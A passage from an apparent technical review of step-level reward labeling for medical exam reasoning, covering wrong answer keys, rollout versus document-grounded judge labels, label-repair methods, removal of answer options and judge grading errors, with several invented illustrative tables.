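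Shao and colleagues removed far fewer questions when they built a benchmark of 862 hard ones. Four medical students reviewed the candidates, and the team dropped a question only if at least two students agreed on the objection. They removed 21 questions: 5 with wrong answers, 5 with too little clinical context and 11 that were clinically irrelevant. The two-vote requirement probably explains some of the difference. The selection probably does too, because they chose questions that fewer than half of the tested models got right, which is a looser condition than requiring all twelve models to get them wrong.

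Wrong keys are concentrated among the questions that models miss. This is a problem for step labeling because developers filter out easy questions to get more informative labels. In the audit's parent study, all twelve models solved the same 52% of MedQA's test questions. If a training set had the same mix and all of its wrong keys were in the other 48%, dropping the easy questions would roughly double the share of wrong keys.

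The filter in MedS3 removes some questions with wrong answer keys, because it discards any question where none of the finished traces match the key. A question therefore produces no labels if the model consistently gives a different answer from the wrong key. The harmful questions are those where a few traces do reach the wrong key, because the errors that led to it are then labeled as good reasoning.

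### Screening questions and traces

None of the studies above tested a screen on step labels, so the suggestions below extend their results. The screen that takes the least compute, and so the place to start, is an options-only run. A developer can hide the question, have the completing model pick an option 15 times, and set the question aside if the model picks the keyed answer at least 8 times on a four-option question, the threshold for ruling out blind guessing. For MedQA's training questions, this takes about 153,000 short answers, compared with the 6.5 million rollouts estimated earlier for labeling. The developer should shuffle the options each time, because a preference for one letter could otherwise look like a cue.

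Keeping only the questions with the lowest options-only scores would go too far. The final subset of *MedQA-MM* has 1,000 questions, chosen partly for difficulty and resistance to shortcuts. Models scored 12.3% on it from the options alone and 5.2% without the image, although at least one of its sources has a chance rate of 20%. Scores that low suggest that the selection favored questions whose cues lead to wrong answers. Such questions would fall in the third row of this section's first table, where sound steps often get bad labels. The selection may also have favored faulty questions. In a separate sample of 70 errors on the subset, 29 were due mainly to problems with the question or data.

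A second run, with the full question but no reasoning steps, identifies both remembered questions and easy ones. Questions that the model nearly always gets right are of little use for labeling, whatever the reason.

Shuffling the options for each rollout also exposes a model that has memorized a letter. If its choice stays on A when the text of option A changes, it isn't using the content. Shuffling won't expose a model that has memorized the text of the answer, and it doesn't remove cues such as the length of an option.

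To remove early answers, a developer could search each trace for an option's name or letter and drop the traces that state a conclusion in the first step. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' penalty gives some reason to doubt methods that rely on wording, but their model was being trained against the penalty, whereas a filter applied once to finished traces doesn't teach the model to evade it. A more robust method is to read the probability of each option's letter after every step and stop labeling the trace once any option passes, say, 95%. This loses few useful labels, because nearly all the later steps would get the same one.

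Disputed keys need to be checked against other models' answers. In the audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key's. The objection to the key was upheld for 59 of the 94. By this count, about a third of the questions set aside for that much agreement would be valid, which is a small loss in a training set of 10,000. A doctor could review the discarded questions and restore the good ones. The comparison can't find a wrong key that the models have all learned from the same question banks, because their answers will match it.

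## Sound steps marked wrong, and how to check a set of labels

A sound step can get a negative label even when the key is right. On a difficult question, the completing model may make the same mistake later in every rollout, so none reaches the keyed answer. If each of N rollouts succeeds with probability q, a hard label is negative with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. A sound step with q = 0.05 gets a negative label 86% of the time with three rollouts, 66% with eight and 46% with 15.

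More rollouts make it less likely that a sound step is marked wrong, but they also let more unsound steps pass. Lucky guesses also protect some sound steps, since a model guessing at random among four options misses eight times in a row only 10% of the time. A success rate of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means the model is strongly biased toward a wrong option.

Yun and colleagues give an example from MedQA's training questions. The patient may have Graves' disease, an autoimmune disease that makes the thyroid overactive and can inflame the tissue around the eyes. Steps 1 and 2 of the trace correctly connect the bulging eyes with the thyroid. Step 5 wrongly attributes the eye symptoms to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, and the trace ends on option E instead of the keyed answer, C. Rollout labeling gave steps 1 and 2 low scores because the reasoning that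 followed them did not reach the keyed answer. Medical experts marked both steps as good and steps 5 and 6 as bad.

### A judge with documents, compared with medical readers

To avoid such labels, Yun and colleagues replaced the rollouts with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each question, a program searches clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference called StatPearls and a collection on rare diseases. It keeps the 32 best documents and gives the judge as many as fit into about 3,000 tokens. The judge reads them with the question and the trace, and marks each step 0 or 1. Labeling the whole training set cost about $20.

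They checked the labels on six training questions, with five traces per question and 180 steps in all. Two senior medical students marked every step independently, and a physician with four years of clinical experience reviewed their marks and settled the disagreements. These are the correlations between each kind of label and the human marks:

| Labels | Three easier questions | Three hard questions |
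|---|---|---|
| Soft, from rollouts | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard, from rollouts | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On the easier questions, the judge was only slightly better than the hard labels. On the hard questions, the rollout labels correlated only weakly with the readers' judgments, as we'd expect if many sound steps were marked wrong because none of their rollouts succeeded. But a correlation doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so the table can't show how many disagreements were false negatives.

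Six questions is also a small sample. If the steps were split evenly and independent, the 95% interval for 0.34 would run from about 0.14 to 0.51, and the interval for 0.71 from about 0.59 to 0.80. The true uncertainty is larger because steps from the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The gap on hard questions is probably real, but its size could easily differ on another three questions.

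"Hard" here means that Llama-3.1-8B got the question right less than 10% of the time, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. A strong distractor or a wrong answer key could cause that.

A wrong key would also mislead the judge, because Yun and colleagues give it the keyed answer and instruct it to mark a step 0 if the explanation doesn't match. If the adrenal question's key had been recorded as B, a judge following this instruction would have to reject the correct argument for A. The labels therefore still depend on the answer key, although they no longer depend on whether a model can finish the reasoning.

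Having the answer key probably also explains some of the judge's advantage on hard questions. The judge can work backward from the key to find where a trace went wrong, while a model completing the trace has to find the answer itself. Yun and colleagues tested the judge without the documents but not without the key, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The prompt is also limited because it describes the traces as "wrong solutions". That description fits the Graves' trace, but it's less clear how the method would treat the adrenal trace, which reaches the right answer through a false step.

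### Why choosing answers is a poor test of labels

Yun and colleagues also trained reward models on the different labels and used each one to choose among 64 sampled traces. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, two of which involve open-ended diagnosis, for three answering models. The third model is Llama, fine-tuned on traces that their own reward model had ranked highly.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraMedical-8B | Fine-tuned Llama |
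|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 70.03 | 70.79 | 70.82 |
| Best-of-N, soft rollout labels | 68.99 | 71.14 | 68.78 |
| Best-of-N, hard rollout labels | 67.49 | 69.72 | 67.30 |
| Best-of-N, MedS3's reward model | 68.79 | 69.31 | 67.16 |
| Best-of-N, judge with documents | 72.39 | 72.35 | 72.72 |

The reward models trained on rollout labels did worse than self-consistency in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was soft labels with UltraMedical. When the reward scores only weighted the votes, all nine beat plain self-consistency, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, so the scores contained some useful information.

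This comparison may be unfair to rollout labels, because Yun and colleagues rated each trace by its lowest-scoring step, a rule that suits judge labels better than rollout labels in mathematics. A fairer test would have used the last step's score for the rollout labels.

More importantly, success at choosing answers says little about whether the step labels are right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared reward models trained on labels from three sources. It tested them both on choosing among eight solutions and on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution:

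| Source of labels | Solutions in training | Accuracy, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The reward model trained on human labels used the least data and was the best at finding errors, but it was the worst at choosing answers. Self-consistency scored 66.2, higher than any of the three reward models. In best-of-N, a reward model loses a point when it rejects a correct answer because of a false step, even though process reward models are meant to reject such answers.

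The same researchers looked separately at solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, like the adrenal trace. Among 259 such solutions to very hard problems, a reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels located the error in 1.2%, and one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%. A developer who checked only final-answer accuracy would miss this difference.

### Three repairs tested in mathematics

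Consensus filtering keeps a trace only if rollouts and a judge model agree on where its first error is. *The Lessons* applied it to 860,000 solutions and kept about 40%. A reward model trained on the filtered set was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels. It was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels, so in this comparison, adding rollouts to the judge reduced the training data needed but didn't clearly improve accuracy.

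Filtering discards traces instead of correcting them. In the Graves' example, rollouts would put the first error at step 1 and the judge would put it at step 5, so the whole trace would be discarded, including its two sound early steps. The adrenal trace would also be discarded, since hard labels mark no error in it and a competent judge would mark the first error at step 2. These are the cases a medical reward model most needs to be trained on. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the judge has seen the key, because a wrong key can then produce the same error in both methods.

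The researchers also tried raising the threshold for a good label from one successful rollout in eight to as many as seven. Performance fell as the threshold rose, and they recommend accepting a single success. In mathematics, where a model can seldom guess the answer, a stricter threshold mostly rejects more sound steps. The advice doesn't apply to four-option questions, where one success in eight is below the chance rate of one in four.

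*SCAN* uses no judge and starts from the completing model's success rate on the question alone, which it calls self-confidence. It compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions with low self-confidence. Labels that placed it too late were concentrated on high-confidence questions for a strong mathematics model, which could correct mistakes, and were spread more evenly for Llama.

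The method has three parts:

1. If the model usually solves a question, its traces with the right answer count as fully correct, without any rollouts from their steps.
2. Rollouts go only to traces with a wrong answer, again on questions with high self-confidence.
3. Just before the first step with no successful rollouts, hard labels give way to soft ones, because the true error is often a step or two earlier. The soft label is min(c/s, 1), where c is the success rate after the step and s is the self-confidence.

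Dividing by s keeps a sound step from getting a low label just because the completing model is weak. If the model solves a question 40% of the time from the start and 40% of the time after a sound first step, the step's label is 1 instead of 0.4. *SCAN* reports needing only 6% of the computing that ordinary rollout labeling takes.

Two of these parts would work poorly on medical exams. The first would accept the adrenal trace as fully correct, because the model solved that question six times in eight in the invented rollouts used earlier. The division fails when s comes from guessing. If a model guesses among four options both before and after a false step, that step's label is 0.25/0.25 = 1. Restricting the method to high-confidence questions avoids most cases of guessing, but it also removes the hard questions, where false negatives are common.

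Xie and colleagues use the reward model to revise the labels it was trained on. They first discount rollouts that succeed by correcting the step, and train a reward model on the resulting labels. The reward model then scores every step. Where a score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts over. They run three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

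Revising labels with a reward model works if the wrong labels are scattered, so that the model learns the general pattern and its scores conflict with the exceptions. But exam shortcuts produce systematic errors. If many false steps are labeled good because the answer options give the answer away, the reward model will learn to rate such steps as good, and its revisions could relabel as good some false steps that were correctly labeled bad.

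The table shows how the repairs did on ProcessBench. All the reward models started from versions of the same mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The overall score depends on both finding errors and accepting correct solutions, and the last two columns show these separately for the olympiad problems.

| Training labels | Overall score | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
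| People | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Rollouts (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Rollouts with self-corrections discounted | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| The same, with revised labels | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| *SCAN*, larger version | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Consensus filtering, larger version | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% |

*SCAN* and the revised labels match or slightly beat human labels overall, but they reject far more correct solutions on hard problems. The revision was aimed at false negatives in particular, but it barely changed the share of correct solutions accepted on olympiad problems. Nearly all of the gain on those problems came from catching more errors. Consensus filtering has the best result by a wide margin, but it used about 1.5 million solutions and a judge with 72 billion parameters, so the comparison also reflects differences in scale.

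The developers tested all three repairs only in mathematics. Consensus filtering looks like the safest to try in medicine, because a judge with documents uses evidence that doesn't come from the rollouts. The other two rely on the completing model or the reward model to detect its own mistakes.

### Finding planted errors in medical reasoning

Zheng and colleagues built MedPRMBench to test whether a reward model can find errors in medical reasoning, regardless of the final answer. They took questions from seven medical datasets and kept those that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly at most half the time. Experts had already written the reasoning for one dataset, and strong language models wrote it for the others, where the researchers kept the first trace that reached the answer in the key. They then made a second version of each trace with planted errors of 14 types, such as a skipped safety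 check or a conclusion without evidence. Physicians reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, 13,000 traces and 113,910 labeled steps.

The main score averages two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognizing correct steps. A model that marks every step correct scores 38.5.

| Model | Main score | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
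| GPT-5.4 as judge | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 as judge | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Yun and colleagues' reward model | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |

The model that flags the most wrong steps has the lowest score in the table because it also flags 84% of the correct ones. Yun and colleagues' reward model has the same problem to a lesser degree. It rejected three in five correct steps here, even though the judge labels it was trained on agreed well with medical readers on six questions.

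The 8-billion-parameter reward model got the top score partly because Zheng and colleagues trained it on 6,870 other questions with errors planted in the same way. They also trained a simple word-counting classifier that received one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the trace. This classifier scored 67.6 on a matched set of steps, so the wording alone often reveals a planted error. Results on errors that models make naturally could be considerably lower.

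Even with this advantage, the trained model missed many errors of omission. It flagged 97.5% of steps with a quantitative error, but only 68.8% of those with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those that skipped a prerequisite. Answer-key labels would probably do worse on omissions, because a trace that recommends the right drug without asking about allergies usually still reaches the keyed option.

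Physician review improved the labels. Without it, the reward model flagged 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7%, averaged over three training runs, and raised false alarms on 5.6% of error-free traces instead of 2.1%. But the reward model did worse than self-consistency in most of its best-of-N tests, which is another reason not to judge labels by best-of-N results.

The benchmark doesn't settle how well answer-key labels work in medicine, because neither of the two medical reward models in the results was trained on rollout labels. A mathematics model trained on rollout labels found only 5.5% of the planted medical errors, and one trained on human labels found 4.7%, so the unfamiliar subject was probably the main obstacle for both.

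### An audit of a label set

A developer can check a set of step labels for a small fraction of the cost of labeling every step by hand. The procedure below combines parts of these studies, but none of them tested the whole procedure.

About 15 rollouts from the question alone, before any reasoning step, give a baseline success rate for every later value and a way to sort the questions by difficulty. These rollouts should use the same completing model and answer format as the labels. If the model succeeds less often than chance, someone should check the answer key before anyone interprets the labels.

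One way to check the labels is to **insert a known error** by writing a false version of a sound step and running rollouts from both versions. In the adrenal trace, "the pituitary is releasing more ACTH" would become "the pituitary is releasing too little ACTH". A harmless rewording of the true step is a useful control, because any change in wording can shift the success rate a little.

One pair is weak evidence, because with 15 rollouts from each version and success rates around 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 0.15. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the rollout noise to about 0.015. If the average success rate barely drops after the errors, the steps have little effect on the rollouts' answers. The errors should include some that wouldn't change the answer, such as a skipped allergy check, to show what the labels can't detect.

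**Clinicians should read a sample drawn by difficulty.** The developer should draw a fixed number of steps from each difficulty group, because a simple random sample would contain too few hard questions, where most false negatives are. The readers shouldn't see the labels, and they should judge each step before they see the key. They also need to know whether "good" means that this step is correct or that every step so far is. Two clinicians should read each step so that the developer can measure how often they disagree. If a step takes three minutes, two readings of 300 steps take 30 hours, or about $6,000 at the $200 an hour mentioned earlier.

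**Report the two kinds of error separately.** The false negative rate is the share of sound steps with a bad label, and the false positive rate is the share of unsound steps with a good label. The counts in this table are invented:

| Success from the bare question | Sound steps | Of these, labeled bad | Unsound steps | Of these, labeled good | Labels that agree with the readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
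| Below 30% | 60 | 27 (45%) | 40 | 14 (35%) | 59% |
| 30% to 75% | 75 | 9 (12%) | 25 | 14 (56%) | 77% |
| Above 75% | 90 | 1 (1%) | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90% |
| All | 225 | 37 (16%) | 75 | 37 (49%) | 75% |

Agreement is highest on the easiest questions, at 90%, but the labels there approve nine of ten unsound steps, so marking every step good would have done just as well. On the hardest questions, nearly half of the sound steps are marked bad. The easiest group needs harder questions or a weaker completing model, while the hardest needs a judge with documents or a stronger completing model.

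The bottom row describes the sample, not the full label set, because the sample has equal numbers of steps from each group. If half of all steps came from the easiest questions, 30% from the middle group and 20% from the hardest, the false positive rate would be 56% instead of 49%, and the false negative rate would be 11% instead of 16%.

Rates estimated from small counts also need confidence intervals. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Sound steps usually outnumber unsound ones on easy questions, so the developer may have to read several hundred steps from those questions to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

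## Removing the options and keeping the reference answer

Lucky guesses and easy eliminations depend on the list of answer options. A developer can delete the list and keep the text of the keyed option as a reference answer. A program or a judge model then compares each rollout's free-text answer with this reference. This changes the test for a correct rollout but not the label formulas.

The adrenal question would end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and its reference answer would be "primary adrenal insufficiency". The developer also needs new traces, because the old ones refer to option letters. In the new version, step 3 reads "SIADH is unlikely" instead of "C is out". Step 5 ends with "The diagnosis is Addison disease", which is another name for primary adrenal insufficiency.

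This table gives invented results for eight rollouts from each prefix. The strict judge accepts synonyms but requires the primary form, while the lenient judge also accepts plain "adrenal insufficiency".

| Prefix ends with | With options | Free text, exact match | Free text, strict judge | Free text, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Step 1: lack of cortisol and aldosterone | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
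| Step 2: reversed claim about ACTH | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Step 3: SIADH ruled out | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Step 4: hypothyroidism ruled out | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Step 5: Addison disease | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the strict judge, only the false step gets a bad hard label. Exact matching gives a bad label to every step after the first, including the correct conclusion, because "Addison disease" isn't the recorded string. The lenient judge gives every step a good label, since three rollouts after step 2 end on "adrenal insufficiency" with no type given. As before, the false claim also lowers the soft labels of the sound steps after it. With the strict judge, steps 3 and 4 drop to 0.125.

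### How much the options contribute

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with and without the options. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't one of the twelve, graded the free-text answers using one fixed set of instructions. It received the question, the text of the keyed option and the model's answer, but not the keyed letter. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

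Every model did worse. GPT-5.6 Luna fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, fell the most, from 78.8% to 38.8%.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%. They tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases and revealed each case's findings over several turns of a conversation. The two formats also had different instructions, so removing the options may not explain the whole drop.

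| Questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal: MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% |
| Fang and colleagues: MedQA | 73.7% | 55.8% |
| MedMCQA, diagnosis questions only | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Public dermatology cases | 79.7% | 44.3% |

Neither study labeled steps, but their exam scores show that a completing model's success rate can change greatly when the options are removed.

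### Why the drop isn't all guessing

The twelve models answered 50.9% of the questions correctly in free text and 82.3% with the options. If they got all those same free-text questions right again with the options, blind guessing among four options on the rest would have brought their score to only 63.2%. To reach 82.3%, they must have picked the keyed option on about 64% of the questions they missed in free text, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

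Elimination probably explains some of the difference, but recalling an answer is also harder than recognizing it. A doctor who can't think of a rare disease may see that it fits when someone names it. That recognition is medical knowledge that the free-text score doesn't measure.

A model may also produce the keyed answer but rank a different one first. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, let models give a ranked list of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 49.2% with a single free-text answer and 68.5% with a list. Its lists averaged 3.4 answers, and the correct answer, when present, ranked 1.4 on average. Some improvement is inevitable because a list gives a model several attempts, but the correct answer's high average rank suggests that many of the single-answer misses were close.

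In the same study, however, seven of the 15 models scored more than three percentage points higher without options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the largest gain, from 13.4% on multiple choice to 43.2% on free text. A multiple-choice score that low suggests the model often failed to return a readable letter. The two scores also cover different questions, because a language model left out those it classified as impossible to convert. These results are a good reason to check for formatting failures, but they don't show that free text is easier.

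Removing the options can also change how much a model reasons. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, with the options and about 530 without them. Some of its 36.8-point drop may come from reasoning less.

Finally, many questions make no sense without their options. "Which of the following is true of the lower second molar?" has hundreds of correct answers. A diagnosis question is much more likely to have one natural answer. This may explain the difference between the two MedMCQA rows in the table above, where accuracy fell by 35.6 points on a general sample but by only 14.1 points on diagnosis questions. The studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

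### Screening out unsuitable questions

A screen for open-ended MedQA should remove three kinds of question:

- **Questions with missing material.** If the question refers to an ECG or a photograph that isn't in the dataset, the model may be unable to answer it.
- **Questions that ask for an exception or the least likely option.** "Which of these is least likely to raise the potassium?" has a definite answer among four options. Without them, almost any unrelated drug or disease would do.
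- **Questions whose text doesn't determine the reference answer.** Several treatments may be reasonable for a patient, and only the options show which one the examiners had in mind.

A program can flag questions that are likely to be unsuitable, and a language model can then check them. Dropping only the questions the model judges unsuitable keeps more data, but it also keeps doubtful questions. Roughly nine in ten of MedQA's US training questions pass a lenient screen like this. These are mostly patient cases with a diagnosis, mechanism or treatment as the answer, and their stems and reference answers are unchanged.

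Simple text rules are probably not enough to identify exam questions that make sense without options. Lasik and colleagues used such rules to select Polish exam questions, then asked medical experts to grade answers to some of them. The experts could reject a question as unclear or invalid, and did so in 167 of 1,200 annotations, or about 14%.

Chen and colleagues had used a stricter conversion in December 2024 to train HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model. From the 192,000 exam questions mentioned earlier, they removed short questions, those that three small models all answered correctly, those that asked for an incorrect option, and those with several correct answers. GPT-4o then removed questions whose answer might be ambiguous and rewrote the remaining 40,000 in open-ended form.

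They used half of these questions to collect reasoning for fine-tuning. GPT-4o answered each question, and a verifier, also GPT-4o, compared the answer with the reference. If the answer was wrong, the model checked its work, corrected it, went back to an earlier point or tried a new approach, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. They used the other half to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The verifier judged only the final answer in both stages, so the reasoning itself was still unchecked after the options were removed.

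### Errors in grading free text

Comparing option letters is almost error-free, but exact matching of free text is very unreliable. In tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 9.3% when graded by exact match and 47.0% when graded by a judge model. Looser text matching also misses many valid answers. When Fang and colleagues accepted only answers that were similar enough to the keyed option, the measured average accuracy was 35.0%. Adding a judge for unresolved answers raised it to 57.0%.

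Chen and colleagues checked 200 grading decisions by hand. GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for a program that searched the response for the reference answer. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier that was more than 90% accurate.

More recent checks of judge models give very different impressions. The judge that Nananukul and Kejriwal used got the easy cases right, accepting all 3,892 answers that repeated the keyed option word for word and rejecting all 482 that repeated a wrong option. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 other verdicts and called the last one borderline, because the model had answered "DNA damage" when the key specified double-strand breaks. But the expert saw each verdict and the judge's reason before rating it, which may have encouraged agreement.

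Reviews by physicians who didn't see the verdicts were less favorable. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge. It was given the original options but not the key, and it chose the option that matched the model's answer. Two residents reviewed the answers and confirmed the match in 46 of 67 ratings of accepted answers. They found a missed match in only 1 of 68 ratings of rejected answers, so the judge's errors were mostly in the model's favor. When the residents didn't confirm a match, the model had usually named a related diagnosis, such as a narrower form of the keyed disease or a condition linked to it.

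Lasik and colleagues compared a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with medical experts on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.649. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 16% of the answers the experts rejected and rejected about 15% of those they accepted. A similar calculation for GPT-5-mini, using the residents' confirmation rate, suggests that it accepted about 14% of wrong answers.

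A senior physician reviewed 74 of the Polish disagreements to find the causes. Some answers were less specific than the key, and others addressed a valid reading of the question that the examiners hadn't intended. Some added unnecessary content that contained a mistake. The rest used medical terms that were misspelled, misused or invented, which may be more common when models write in Polish.

Error rates of this size undo much of the benefit of removing the options. If every rollout gives a wrong answer and the judge's errors are independent, this is the chance that at least one rollout still counts as correct:

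| Rollouts | Judge accepts 1% of wrong answers | 5% | 16% | Blind guess among five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 40.7% | 48.8% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 33.7% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| 15 | 14.0% | 53.7% | 92.7% | 96.5% |

In practice the judge's errors won't be independent, because rollouts for the same question often give the same answer. If the judge wrongly accepts "adrenal insufficiency" once, it will probably accept it every time. This makes the errors easier to fix, because a developer can collect the distinct answers to each question, have the judge grade each one once, and ask a clinician to check the doubtful ones. For the adrenal question, the clinician might accept "Addison disease" and "autoimmune adrenalitis" but reject "adrenal insufficiency" and "hypopituitarism".

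Grading only the distinct answers also saves money. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $105 on roughly 62,000 judgments, some of them for another experiment. At that rate, grading each of the 6.5 million rollouts estimated earlier for MedQA would cost about $11,000.

### Fewer lucky hits, more missed successes

The earlier example of 1,000 steps, half of them sound, can show the whole trade. Suppose that removing the options lowers the success rate from 80% to 50% after a sound step and from 20% to 1% after an unsound one. With three rollouts per step and hard labels, the errors would be about:

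| Format and grading | Unsound steps labeled good | Sound steps labeled bad | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | 244 | 4 | 248 |
| Free text, perfect grading | 15 | 62 | 77 |
| Free text, judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones | 43 | 68 | 111 |
| Free text, judge accepts 16% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones | 211 | 61 | 272 |

With a good judge, removing the options eliminates more than half of the errors. With a judge as unreliable as the one in the Polish study, it produces slightly more errors and many more false negatives than keeping the options. The judge's accuracy on the developer's own questions therefore matters more than the theoretical chance of guessing a free-text answer.

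A weak completing model's success rate may fall further than the assumed drop from 80% to 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind MedS3, fell from 67.5% to 35.1% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. If a sound step's success rate fell to 20%, three rollouts would label it bad 51% of the time even with perfect grading. More rollouts would make this error less likely, but they would also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer.

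### When to convert, keep the options or drop the question

Removing the options works well for questions with one short answer that has a manageable number of names, such as a diagnosis or the organism causing an infection. The completing model should also sometimes reach that answer. About 15 free-text rollouts from the question alone are enough for a first check. If none succeeds, a stronger completing model may help, but the reference answer or the grading could also be wrong.

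The options should stay when they define the task. A question about the next step for the adrenal patient might have "measure morning cortisol" as its key, but a doctor could also defend an ACTH stimulation test or immediate hydrocortisone. Without the options, these reasonable answers would be marked wrong. With them, guessing and elimination must be addressed through better distractors and stricter thresholds. Keeping the options isn't necessarily worse, since Guo and colleagues' questions with curated options did about one point better than questions without options in training on final answers.

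Taveekitworachai and colleagues also found that training on converted questions can work less well than training on the multiple-choice originals. They trained the same base model on each format by reinforcement learning and tested it on free-text questions. It scored 46.3% after multiple-choice training and 25.2% after free-text training. Unstable training could explain such a large gap, so the result doesn't show that multiple-choice training is generally better.

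A question should be excluded if it has no dependable answer with or without its options. This includes questions that depend on a missing image, have corrupted text in their options, or have a key that a clinician disputes, since deleting the options doesn't correct a wrong key.

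## Labeling steps in clinical cases without an answer key

Real clinical cases come without options or a key, so a developer who wants to label reasoning about them needs another anchor, meaning something known to compare rollouts or steps with. What is available depends on the case, as three versions of the adrenal patient's story illustrate:

| Situation | Example | Possible anchor |
|---|---|---|
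| Recorded diagnosis | A published report of her case ends with "primary adrenal insufficiency" | The recorded diagnosis |
| Several acceptable answers | Her doctor asks what to do next and could defend a cortisol test, an ACTH stimulation test or immediate hydrocortisone | A rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for a good answer |
| Unknown or disputed outcome | She moves away before anyone measures her ACTH, and two specialists disagree about whether her adrenals or her pituitary failed | Facts in her record and in medical references, and the specialists' separate opinions |

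### Cases with a recorded diagnosis

MedCaseReasoning is a dataset built from published case reports. Each case has a presentation, a section of reasoning and a final diagnosis, and the training set contains 13,092 cases. A developer can run rollouts from these cases in the same way as from exam questions without answer options.

Doctors write case reports for readers who will learn the answer anyway, so some of the original presentations include the diagnosis or the result of a confirmatory test. If the adrenal patient's presentation included an ACTH stimulation test that failed to raise her cortisol, nearly every rollout would end on adrenal insufficiency, regardless of what was in the steps.

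Rewriting the presentations of all 13,092 cases reduces this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one from the source report, with instructions to keep the symptoms and first findings and leave out conclusions and confirmatory results. The recorded diagnoses stayed the same.

Rewriting a case can also remove too much. If the confirmatory test was the only finding that separated two diseases, the shortened case no longer determines the diagnosis, and a sound argument for the other disease gets bad labels. A doctor could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of rewritten cases without seeing the diagnoses.

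### Scoring a step by the likelihood of the diagnosis

Matching text is a poor way to judge intermediate steps, because a useful step may never name the disease. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, instead measure how much a step raises the probability of the recorded diagnosis. Their model searches medical documents for up to three rounds, summarizes what it finds and then gives a diagnosis. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, scores the recorded diagnosis. If the diagnosis a consists of L tokens, its score in a given context is

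S(a | context) = (1/L) Σₗ log p(aₗ | context, a₁, …, aₗ₋₁).

The gain from a summary is the score with the summary minus the score from the case alone. If the score rises from −1.6 to −0.9, the gain is 0.7, so the typical probability per token has about doubled. Only summaries whose gain is at least the median of the positive gains in their training batch receive a reward.

The rule for searches is stricter, because a search earns a reward only if its gain is larger than the previous search's gain. Suppose the score is −2.0 for the case alone, and −1.5, −0.8 and −0.6 with the documents from three successive searches. The gains are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The second search earns a reward, but the third doesn't, even though it also made the diagnosis more likely.

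Miao and colleagues trained on MedDDx-Plus, a set of symptom descriptions with recorded diagnoses, and tested on it and three other datasets. Their measure averages exact matches with a score for how close the predicted diagnosis is to the correct one in a standard classification of diseases. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 24.7, compared with 22.2 for an earlier method that scores searches with the model being trained. Most of the gain came from MedDDx-Plus, where the score rose by 6.7 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 points on the other three datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method scored 15.7 on open-ended MedQA, below the earlier method's 17.8.

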